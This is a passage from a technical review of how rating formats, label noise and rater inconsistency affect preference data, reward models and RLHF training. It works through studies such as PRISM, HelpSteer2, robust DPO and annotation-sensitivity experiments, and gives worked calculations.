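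| Genuine but unsettled | An answer agreeing with a user's view of insurrection leaders: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

This distinction affects which remedy to choose. If a rater prefers one answer in 75 percent of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Training on ratings from someone who has no preference only adds noise.

The counts don't show how common each category is in preference data, because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by content. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar remarks became non-attitudes, because the researchers reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They cite this pattern as support for the categories, but their coding rules nearly guarantee it. As they acknowledge, a non-attitude and a very unstable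 constructed preference can produce the same scores.

Some cases may have a simpler explanation, which is that the person never moved the slider and so gave no rating. Kirk and colleagues found a spike in PRISM scores at 50, the slider's starting position. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50.

The scores may not come from different times either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the participant saw two answers from the same model, which could be identical. Several of the printed examples are follow-up messages, such as thanks for advice. A person is unlikely to have typed the same thanks in two conversations and received the same reply, so the two copies probably appeared together. Someone who saw two identical answers might well have moved one slider and ignored the other. A "same" button would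 have let them record correctly that the answers were equal.

### Inconsistent raters and lower harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the results. To show this, they used a different measure, based on how much a person's PluriHarms scores vary within a theme such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of their scores picked at random

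A ratio near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's, and a person's ratio correlated at −0.65 with their average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

However, the ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their judgments. The prompts within a theme range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully tells them apart gets a higher ratio than one who scores them all 90. The scale's upper limit of 100 can also produce the correlation, by making strict raters look more consistent than lenient ones even if both groups are equally steady. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts in a severe theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, a variance of 200. A stricter rater who would add 40 to each has to stop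 at 100, which gives one score of 90 and four of 100, a variance of 16. Milder themes leave more room on the scale, so the stricter rater's general variance falls less and the ratio drops.

In the simulation, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 11.3 percent of prompts, not the reported 18.6 percent. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6 percent figure seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Similarly, the 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

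Some flips are likely with any change of raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64 percent to be in the middle three of the 11 harm levels. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many flips to expect by chance. A flip doesn't show which label is right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

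### Inattention and richer noise models

Inattention could explain many of the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues call non-attitudes. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear items, and that they vary with wording and content. This is good evidence that the inconsistencies don't come from just a few careless people, and traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted who was inconsistent. But a person who passes an attention check can still lose interest when asked to rate a greeting.

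Another objection is that statisticians can already model such errors, for example with a Bradley-Terry model that gives each rater their own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their categories need different treatments, which extra noise parameters don't provide. They add that the errors lean towards permissive judgments, so they are not symmetric noise. This second reply is weaker, because a model could include each rater's leniency as well as their noise, and because the evidence for the lean depends on the inconsistency ratio.

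Both disputes would be easier to settle if developers deliberately had raters judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. A developer who repeats some items in the same format and some in another can also tell how much the format changes ratings beyond their ordinary variation. Repeats test only reliability, so they can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

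### Ratings and rankings of the same conversations

PRISM and PluriHarms contain no separate pairwise choices to compare with the scores. A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models at once. After each set of four conversations, participants ranked the four and also rated each from 0 to 100, which allows a similar comparison.

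The top-rated conversation was also ranked first in 68.8 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent by chance. Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.57, which, if there were no ties, means that about 78 percent of pairs were in the same order. People rated and ranked the conversations in the same sitting, which probably raised the agreement. As in the annotation experiments, nobody repeated a format on the same items, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement came from the change of format.

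The ratings did show a difference that the rankings did not. Participants rated a model personalised to them 1.46 points higher than one trained on everyone's preferences, a small but significant gap. The two models did not differ significantly in how often they were ranked first.

Participants' general views seemed much steadier than their scores. When shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with one's own words is easy, but the result suggests people can have lasting views about AI and still rate individual answers inconsistently.

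### Estimated errors in datasets of choices

Most pairwise datasets record only one choice per pair, so some researchers use a model to estimate how many labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, applied Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, to five datasets.

| Dataset | Type of judgment | Labels flagged |
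|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm, 0–3 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, 0–4 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | LLM judge's overall score, 1–10 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Pairwise choice | 39.0% |
| SHP | Choice inferred from Reddit votes | 47.8% |

Cleanlab needs a prediction for every item from a model trained without that item's label. Researchers get these predictions by training on part of the data and predicting the rest, in rotation. For each label, Cleanlab averages the model's probability for that label over the items that carry it. It then flags an item as a suspected error if the model's probability for a different label is above that other label's average.

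This method can count honest disagreement as error. Suppose 70 percent of raters always prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and the dataset records one rater's choice per pair. A good model learns to predict "short" with 70 percent probability. If the short answer comes first in half of the pairs, the average probability for "first answer is better" among pairs with that label is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The predicted probability of 0.7 for the short answer exceeds this average, so the tool flags every choice of the detailed answer. The estimated error rate is then 30 percent, even though every rater reported their real preference.

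The HH-RLHF figure has another problem. Pan and colleagues model one answer at a time, and their 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set, so each sample is probably a single answer labelled "chosen" or "rejected". A good answer can be rejected because it was compared with a better one, but the model isn't given the other answer.

A simple case shows how this makes the tool flag correct labels as errors. Suppose answers have qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1, each faces a random competitor, and raters always choose the better one. An answer of quality q then wins with probability q. This probability averages 2/3 among chosen answers and 1/3 among rejected ones, so the tool flags rejected answers with a quality above 2/3 and chosen answers with a quality below 1/3. It flags one label in nine, although every label is correct. If the two answers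 to each prompt are so similar that the model can only guess, the tool flags about half of the labels, and the estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP are not far below that.

For the same reason, the table doesn't show that ratings contain fewer errors than choices. A model can predict an answer's helpfulness score from that answer alone but needs to see both answers to predict a choice.

Comparing human judgments also suggests that 39 percent is too high for a rate of random error. Two raters who each made independent errors at that rate would contradict each other on 2 × 0.39 × 0.61 = 48 percent of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave opposite verdicts on only 19 percent of pairs from Anthropic's dataset. On another 22 percent, just one student called a tie, and counting half of those as opposite verdicts would raise the total to only 30 percent. This is a rough check, because the students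 were not the original raters and two people can make the same mistake. A firmer estimate would require several people to judge each pair, and some of them to judge it again later.

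## Training experiments: what format errors do to reward models

Random label noise shrinks the gaps between a reward model's scores, but the better answer still scores higher, and more data can make up for the noise. If format bias makes the worse answer score higher, more data with the same bias only makes the error look more certain.

### Random flips

Suppose 80 percent of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B, but each recorded choice has a 20 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, for instance because the rater misread the labels. The recorded share for A consists of the correct votes for A and the flipped votes for B:

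0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68

For any flip rate ε,

recorded share − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε) × (true share − 0.5)

A still ranks first, but the gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns falls from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. Flips also limit the gap to 1.39, however much better A is, because only 80 percent of the recorded choices favour A even if every careful rater prefers it.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats an inattentive annotator as someone who tosses a coin. Half of the tosses land on the right answer, so a flip rate of 20 percent means the annotator was careless on 40 percent of the items. With ratings, if 40 percent of the scores on a seven-point scale are random and average 4, every gap between average ratings shrinks by 40 percent. For example, true averages of 6 and 3 become 5.2 and 3.4. With choices, larger gaps shrink more. Very small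 gaps shrink by 40 percent, a gap of 1.39 by 46 percent and a gap of 3.9 by 66 percent.

Flips also increase the amount of data needed. For a close pair, the recorded share is only 60 percent as far from one half as the true share. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of choices, restoring the original precision takes

1 / (1 − 2ε)² = 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 times as many choices

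When 40 percent of votes are flipped, estimating the gap between two closely matched answers takes 25 times as many comparisons as it would without flips. At any given flip rate, the factor is larger for clearer pairs, because the size of a large gap shows only in the few votes for the worse answer, and flipped votes obscure those. With 20 percent of votes flipped, the Fisher information calculation gives a factor of 3.8 when the true share of votes for the better answer is 80 percent and 24 when it is 98 percent.

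### A bonus for dense answers

Suppose a response format leads raters to favour dense answers, adding 0.5 to those answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry model. A dense answer that is 0.3 worse than a plainer one then looks 0.2 better, and it wins 55 percent of choices between the two instead of 43 percent. The worse answer has an 82 percent chance of winning a majority of 100 choices and a 99.9 percent chance of winning a majority of 1,000.

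To find the bias, the developer needs judgments of the same answers in another format, or answers whose quality is known. The choices alone are not enough, because the raters agree with one another about as well as they would without the bias, and a model trained on half of the choices predicts the other half equally well.

### Selecting the best of 64 answers

Both kinds of error matter when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of many answers, as Bansal and colleagues did with 64. If scores and true quality roughly follow bell curves, the average gain over a random answer is

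gain = ρ × 2.34 × (standard deviation of true quality)

The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. When a reward model selects the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the expected improvement in quality is 2.34 multiplied by ρ, the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the selected answer is on average only 1.17 standard deviations better than the mean. The correlation must hold among answers to the same prompt, because a model that only recognises which prompts are easy could have a high correlation across a whole dataset and still select answers no better than a random choice would.

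The table compares three hypothetical reward models, with the variance of true quality set to 1. The first is trained on clean choices, and its random errors have a variance of 0.25. The second is trained on the same choices with 20 percent flipped, which raises the error variance to 0.69 after correcting for the smaller score gaps that flipping causes. The third has no flipped choices, but its raters give dense answers a bonus that varies as much as quality does and is unrelated to it. The gains are in standard deviations of true quality.

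| Training data | Gain, original number of choices | Gain, 2.8 times as many | Gain, unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean choices | 2.09 | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| 20% flipped | 1.80 | 2.09 | 2.34 |
| Bonus for density | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.65 |

The bias in this example is deliberately large. If half of the answers get a bonus of 0.5 and the rest get none, the gain with unlimited data is still about 2.27, but roughly three quarters of the selected answers are dense, compared with half of the candidates. A moderate format bias can therefore change a model's style a lot while lowering average quality only slightly.

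### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed some of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. With 30 percent of the labels reversed, the models kept 79 to 95 percent of their peak accuracy at picking the better of two answers. Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely noise invariant.

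The percentages understate the loss because guessing is right half the time. If a model's peak accuracy is 70 percent, guessing would still achieve 71 percent of that peak. A model that keeps 79 percent is right about 55 percent of the time, so it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. One that keeps 95 percent has lost about a sixth. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the others were above 90 percent.

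The models' probabilities moved towards 50 percent as more labels were flipped, as the derivation predicts. They moved fastest for HH-RLHF and for a set of choices from Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. Close pairs would have the same effect, though, and the researchers also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair tend to be very similar.

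More surprisingly, flips improved calibration. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30 percent added. Flips should make a well-calibrated model's calibration worse, since it would learn to assign 68 percent when the right figure is 80. The improvement suggests that the original model was overconfident and that the flips happened to offset this. A low calibration error is therefore not evidence of clean labels.

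### Why the same ranking can produce a worse model

Ranking accuracy counts only whether the better answer is ahead, and reinforcement learning also depends on how far ahead it is. Developers usually limit how much training can change the language model. Under the standard form of this limit, the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r / β)

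where r is the reward and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, with a true gap of 1.39 and a β of 0.5. With the correct gap, the trained model produces the better answer 94 percent of the time. With the gap shrunk to 0.75 by flips, it does so 82 percent of the time. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases, but the worse answer becomes three times as common.

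A smaller β can compensate if every gap has shrunk in the same proportion, but it can't restore the difference between a large gap and a much larger one once both have reached the maximum. Best-of-64 selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

### A loss that corrects for flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, measured the effect on trained language models. They mainly studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. If L is the usual loss for a recorded choice and L_rev is the loss for the opposite choice, their corrected loss is

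L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L_rev] / (1 − 2ε)

If the model scores the better answer 1 point higher, the usual loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a flipped one. With 20 percent flips, it averages 0.51. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one, which averages 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the same as with clean data. But the corrected losses are more spread out, so training still needs more data than it would with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), which leads to the same 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor for the number of choices needed.

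To test the method, the researchers had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue film reviews from their first 20 tokens (short pieces of text). A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, scoring positive reviews near 1. They trained on 10,000 pairs with 40 percent of the labels flipped. They also tried a smoothed loss, (1 − ε) × L + ε × L_rev, which some practitioners use against noise. For the second row of the table, they trained a reward model and then optimised the language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

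| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, usual loss | 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The average rewards don't show how unevenly the reviews scored. For ordinary DPO on flipped labels, the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.32, as we would expect if 88 percent of the reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The model probably wrote a clearly negative review about one time in eight, while most of its reviews were as positive as before.

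The smoothed loss pulls probabilities further towards one half. It made DPO worse, which fits the argument about shrunken gaps, but it made PPO better, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. Ranking accuracy is also not always misleading, since Chowdhury and colleagues report that accuracy on clean pairs and average reward were strongly correlated in their experiments.

They also trained on HH-RLHF, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried assumed rates from 10 to 40 percent, and 10 percent worked best, far below the 39 percent of labels that Cleanlab flagged in that dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected loss improved the win rate of Meta's open model Llama-2-7B by 51.2 percent over its starting version, compared with 45.8 percent for ordinary DPO.

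The correction assumes that the minority made mistakes. If 70 percent of people honestly prefer a short answer and the developer assumes that 20 percent of choices were flipped by mistake, the corrected loss trains the reward model toward a share of 83 percent. The correction can also enlarge a format bias. The dense answer that wins 55 percent of choices gets a reward 0.2 higher than the other answer's, and correcting for 20 percent flips that never happened raises this difference to 0.34.

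### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more formats under noise, but with simulated raters and tasks such as making a virtual robot walk. They used the task's true reward to generate six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of existing behaviour, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. Then they trained a reward model on each kind in ten environments and used it to train an agent.

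The group scores and group comparisons generally produced the best agents, and their reward models were less affected by noise than those trained on ratings or pairwise comparisons. This is weak evidence about how the formats perform when people give the judgments. The simulation drew its noise from bell curves, so no format had its own bias, and it scored a group by averaging the true rewards of everything in it, which a person can't do. The researchers also removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, which eliminated the hardest comparisons.

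The correlation between a learned reward and the true one hardly predicted how well the agent trained with it performed. Reward models with a high correlation produced mediocre agents in an environment with a four-legged robot, while some with a low correlation produced agents close to expert level in an environment with a humanoid robot. Moderate noise improved some agents, although it made the reward models less accurate.

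This is consistent with the formula for best-of-64 selection, which applies to a fixed set of candidates. An agent in training moves towards behaviour that the original data may not cover, and the correlation on the original data is weak evidence about the scores there. A developer comparing response formats therefore has to train the final model with each of them, not just compare the reward models.

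### Ratings and graded comparisons in HelpSteer2

The HelpSteer2 data allow a closer comparison of formats for human judgments, because the same annotators scored each answer and then compared the two. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of judgment and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers, one of which is labeled better. They used the preference-strength grades in two ways, subtracting the grade from the score difference or multiplying the loss by it.

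| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Choices, grades ignored | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, grade subtracted | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, loss multiplied | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then graded comparisons, loss multiplied | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Ratings and graded comparisons scored nearly the same, which supports this conclusion, since the standard error of each score is about half a point. The benefit of the grades is less certain. Multiplying the loss by the grade added 1.2 points, but subtracting the grade added nothing, so the gain depends on the method as well as on the information. Further adjusting the best model's weights raised its score to 94.1.

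The order of the tasks may explain much of the similarity. Annotators always scored the answers first, and someone who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the score differences. The two datasets may therefore contain nearly the same judgments in different formats, and annotators who only compared answers might have judged differently. Results also varied by category in ways the overall scores don't show. Training on plain choices worked better than training on helpfulness ratings for mathematics and code (97.9 against 95.8), but worse for safety (90.5 against 94.6) and hard conversational pairs (80.3 against 84.2).

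The advantage of using grades mostly disappeared when the researchers trained language models with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, the version without grades scored 52.8, while the versions with grades scored 52.6 using subtraction and 52.9 using multiplication, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. The training algorithm made a much larger difference. With the same 94.1-point reward model, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 85.0.

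A developer can use the scores of the model trained on ratings to discard answers below a fixed standard, a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Those scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. The scores of the best comparison-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and no score was defined to mean a particular level of helpfulness.

### Labels with more than two levels

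Meta's Llama team collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, treated the two strongest as equal and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, who describe this practice, argue that it wastes data. They give each label a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "same", and train on

L = −Z × log σ(gap) − (1 − Z) × log σ(−gap)

Liu and colleagues' theory rests on one assumption, unbiasedness, which means that for any pair, the average label must equal the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If that share is 80 percent, raters with two options must choose the first answer 80 percent of the time. Raters who can also say "same" might do so 40 percent of the time and choose the first answer the other 60 percent, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Both sets of labels lead to the same reward model in the long run, because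 the loss depends only on the average label. But with the third option, the variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the model needs less data to get there. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, finer labels never make a model more prone to fitting noise than two-way choices do.

Real raters could easily violate the assumption. If they say "same" whenever a pair is tiring to compare, the average moves towards 0.5 and the gap shrinks, as it does with flips. "Slightly better" is even harder to handle. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, so its label should be close to 1, but a rater who considers the mistake trivial will choose "slightly better". Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the label a numerical meaning, but raters must predict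 agreement, and the label no longer records how much the difference matters.

In their experiment, a large reward model supplied a probability for each of about 80,000 pairs, and the researchers drew labels from these probabilities in a way that satisfies the assumption. No people took part, so the experiment can't show how often people violate the assumption. The table gives the accuracy of two small models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

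| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Adding a third level raised the RewardBench score by about 3.5 points, while going from three to five added less than one point. The labels made almost no difference on the original dataset, so a developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

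A second experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a reward model can rank answers accurately and still be badly overconfident. They trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share labelled as ties. Without ties, Gemma ranked 93.6 percent of the held-out pairs correctly, but its average loss against the true probabilities was 6.48. A model that always answered 50 percent would have had a loss of 0.69. With 25 percent ties, accuracy rose only to 94.7 percent, while the loss fell to 0.60. A loss above 6 means that the gaps between scores were far too large. For example, if people split 80 to 20 between two answers and the model scores the more popular one 30 points higher, its loss is about 0.2 × 30 = 6. Reinforcement learning would exploit such a gap, even though the order is right.

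### Judging which preference is stronger

Another way to record strength is to show two preferences and ask which is stronger. A rater might prefer A to B for one prompt and C to D for another, and then say that the first preference matters more. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train on such judgments with

L = −log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference)

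Training changes only the gap of the stronger preference, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker one. The two preferences can come from different prompts, so the judgments contain information that ordinary choices lack, as shown by Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem.

Chittepu and colleagues derived the judgments from language models' scores in UltraFeedback and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. When they used each preference equally often as the stronger one, the model ranked 80.0 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.2 percent for ordinary DPO. When they paired preferences at random, the model ranked only 71.1 percent correctly but wrote better answers, as judged by a larger reward model. It won 62.4 percent of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model, while the more accurate version won 57.8 percent.

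The more accurate version had improved on weak preferences but got worse on strong ones. Its accuracy didn't depend on the judgments of strength. When the researchers replaced those judgments with coin tosses, accuracy rose slightly but the quality of the answers fell. Choosing a response format by ranking accuracy would have led to the wrong decision.

In another test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1 judged the strengths, and the trained model won 62.2 percent of comparisons, versus 56.9 percent for a model trained directly on the score differences. But GPT-4.1 labeled 8 percent of the cases ties and agreed with the order of the score differences in only 75 percent of the rest. No human raters took part in either test. A person would have to read two prompts and four answers for each judgment, so the format would probably take raters a lot of time.

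### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgments from five people, who judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. In one published example, the amount was 6.34 for replacing the error message "#NAME?" with a proper explanation of data structures. In another, it was 0.13 for a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family. The labelers said that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing between the answers. This estimate is anecdotal, but a small difference is plausible because most of the time presumably goes into reading the answers, which both formats require.

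Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on willingness-to-pay amounts and another on choices alone, then compared their predictions with held-out amounts. The model trained on amounts had 56 percent lower squared error. This shows that the amounts are consistent enough for a model to learn from, but not that they measure what people value, because the predictions were tested against more willingness-to-pay amounts. Units may also explain part of the difference, since training on choices alone doesn't teach a model to express the gap between two options in money.

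A smaller experiment used labelers' overall preferences between models as the target. Labelers judged two models on three prompts where the models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for training on choices. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. Amounts were right in 44 of these and choices in 16, with both counted as right when the labeler was indifferent. This is the best evidence for asking for amounts, since it tests the trade-offs between prompts that the impossibility theorem is about. But the same people supplied the amounts and the overall preferences, so a habit such as overvaluing style would affect both.

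The results for language models trained on the full dataset are weaker.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
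| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models scored close to chance on the unweighted measure. The model trained on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as the theory predicts, but its clearest gain was again on a measure based on willingness to pay. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 percent more wins. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so the difference is about ten wins, or one and a half standard errors.

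Whitfill and Slocum used stated amounts for simplicity, though they say collecting real payments would be ideal. People often state higher amounts than they would really pay. Doubling every amount would not change the comparison between prompts, but if people exaggerate more for medical errors than for dull writing, perhaps because stating a large amount sounds responsible, the model learns the exaggeration as a preference.

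### Five versions of one annotation form

Most of these experiments either simulated the labels or collected every format from the same people. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a form and trained classifiers on the resulting labels. The annotators for each version judged the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with three annotators per tweet. The last two columns of the table give the classifiers' accuracy on labels from all five versions combined, as the average of the accuracy on tweets with the property being judged and the accuracy on tweets without it.

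| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| For each tweet, hate speech then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| For each tweet, offensive then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
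| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth version than in the first. Since the researchers assigned people to versions at random, the form caused most of this difference. The differences carried over to the classifiers, whose predictions agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Some of that disagreement would have occurred anyway, because a single, separate group of annotators used each version.

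The effect on accuracy was small, at most 3 points. Classifiers also did no better on labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from other versions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the system trained on the same format as the evaluation did better in each case. This may be because ratings and pairwise choices differ much more than two arrangements of the same screens do.

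Kern and colleagues varied the structure of the task but not the answer scale. In all five versions, annotators decided whether each label applied. The version closest to a change of response format put the labels on a single screen, where annotators ticked those that applied instead of answering a separate question about each. It produced the fewest labels of both kinds. A similar experiment on response formats would randomly assign raters to score answers or choose between them, show both groups the same two answers side by side, and train a model on each group's judgments.

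## Evaluation and audit studies: what format errors do to reported results

Two audits of the same AI outputs can report very different rates of harm because their raters treat unclear cases differently. Suppose 10 percent of a system's outputs are clearly harmful, 70 percent are clearly harmless, and a careful rater could reasonably call the other 20 percent either. If raters must answer yes or no, and say yes to 30 percent of the unclear outputs, the reported rate is

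0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 16 percent

If raters say yes to 70 percent of the unclear outputs, the reported rate is 24 percent. Rating 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000 reduces the sampling error from about 2.3 points either way to 0.7, but the 8-point gap between the audits stays the same.

### Harm rates as ranges

With response sets, raters mark every answer they find reasonable. An auditor can then report, for example, that 10 percent of the outputs are harmful on every reasonable reading and 30 percent are harmful on at least one reading. More ratings won't narrow this range, but a clearer definition of harm might.

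The range matters most when an auditor compares systems. In this example, the forced answers can rank two systems in either order.

| | Clearly harmful | Unclear | Reported rate, yes to 30% of unclear | Reported rate, yes to 70% of unclear | Range from response sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 12% | 10% | 15% | 19% | 12–22% |
| System B | 6% | 25% | 13.5% | 23.5% | 6–31% |

System B has fewer clearly harmful outputs but many more unclear ones. Which system is safer depends on how much the unclear outputs matter. A forced choice makes the raters decide this, and they may not know they are doing so.

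Response sets can understate uncertainty. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research in which people asked to select all the options that applied tended to pick the first plausible one and neglect the rest. If half of the unclear outputs in the first example get only one label for this reason, split evenly between yes and no, the range shrinks from 10–30 percent to 15–25 percent. The paper's own study therefore had its 480 annotators answer yes, no or unsure for each possible category of an image. An auditor could likewise ask two questions about each output, whether "harmful" is a reasonable label and whether "harmless" is.

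### From opinions to recorded answers

Raters can also disagree because they interpret harm differently or because they make mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues separate these causes from the effect of forced choice in the published version of their paper, now titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Their model can be written as

forced answers = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each response set, E gives the probability that a mistake turns one response set into another, and F gives the probability that a rater picks each option when forced to choose only one.

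Suppose 100 raters judge one output. On careful reflection, 20 find only "harmful" reasonable, 50 find only "harmless" reasonable, and 30 find both reasonable. These are real differences of interpretation. Five of the 50 then misread the form and mark "harmful", which changes the counts to 25, 45 and 30. If the form forces a choice and 10 of the 30 who accept both pick "harmful", the recorded result is 35 "harmful" and 65 "harmless". If raters could instead give response sets, marking every label they find reasonable, 55 would mark "harmful" and 75 "harmless", with the 30 who accept both counted twice.

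The forced result of 35 to 65 could equally come from 100 raters who each find only one answer reasonable, and we can't distinguish the two cases by collecting more forced answers.

To recover some of the lost information, Guerdan and colleagues use a number β, the probability that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the opening example, raters who say yes to 30 percent of the unclear outputs answer "harmless" for 84 percent of all outputs, and 14 of those 84 points are unclear outputs. This makes β 14/84, or 0.167. The share of outputs for which "harmful" is reasonable is then

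0.16 + 0.84 × 0.167 = 30 percent

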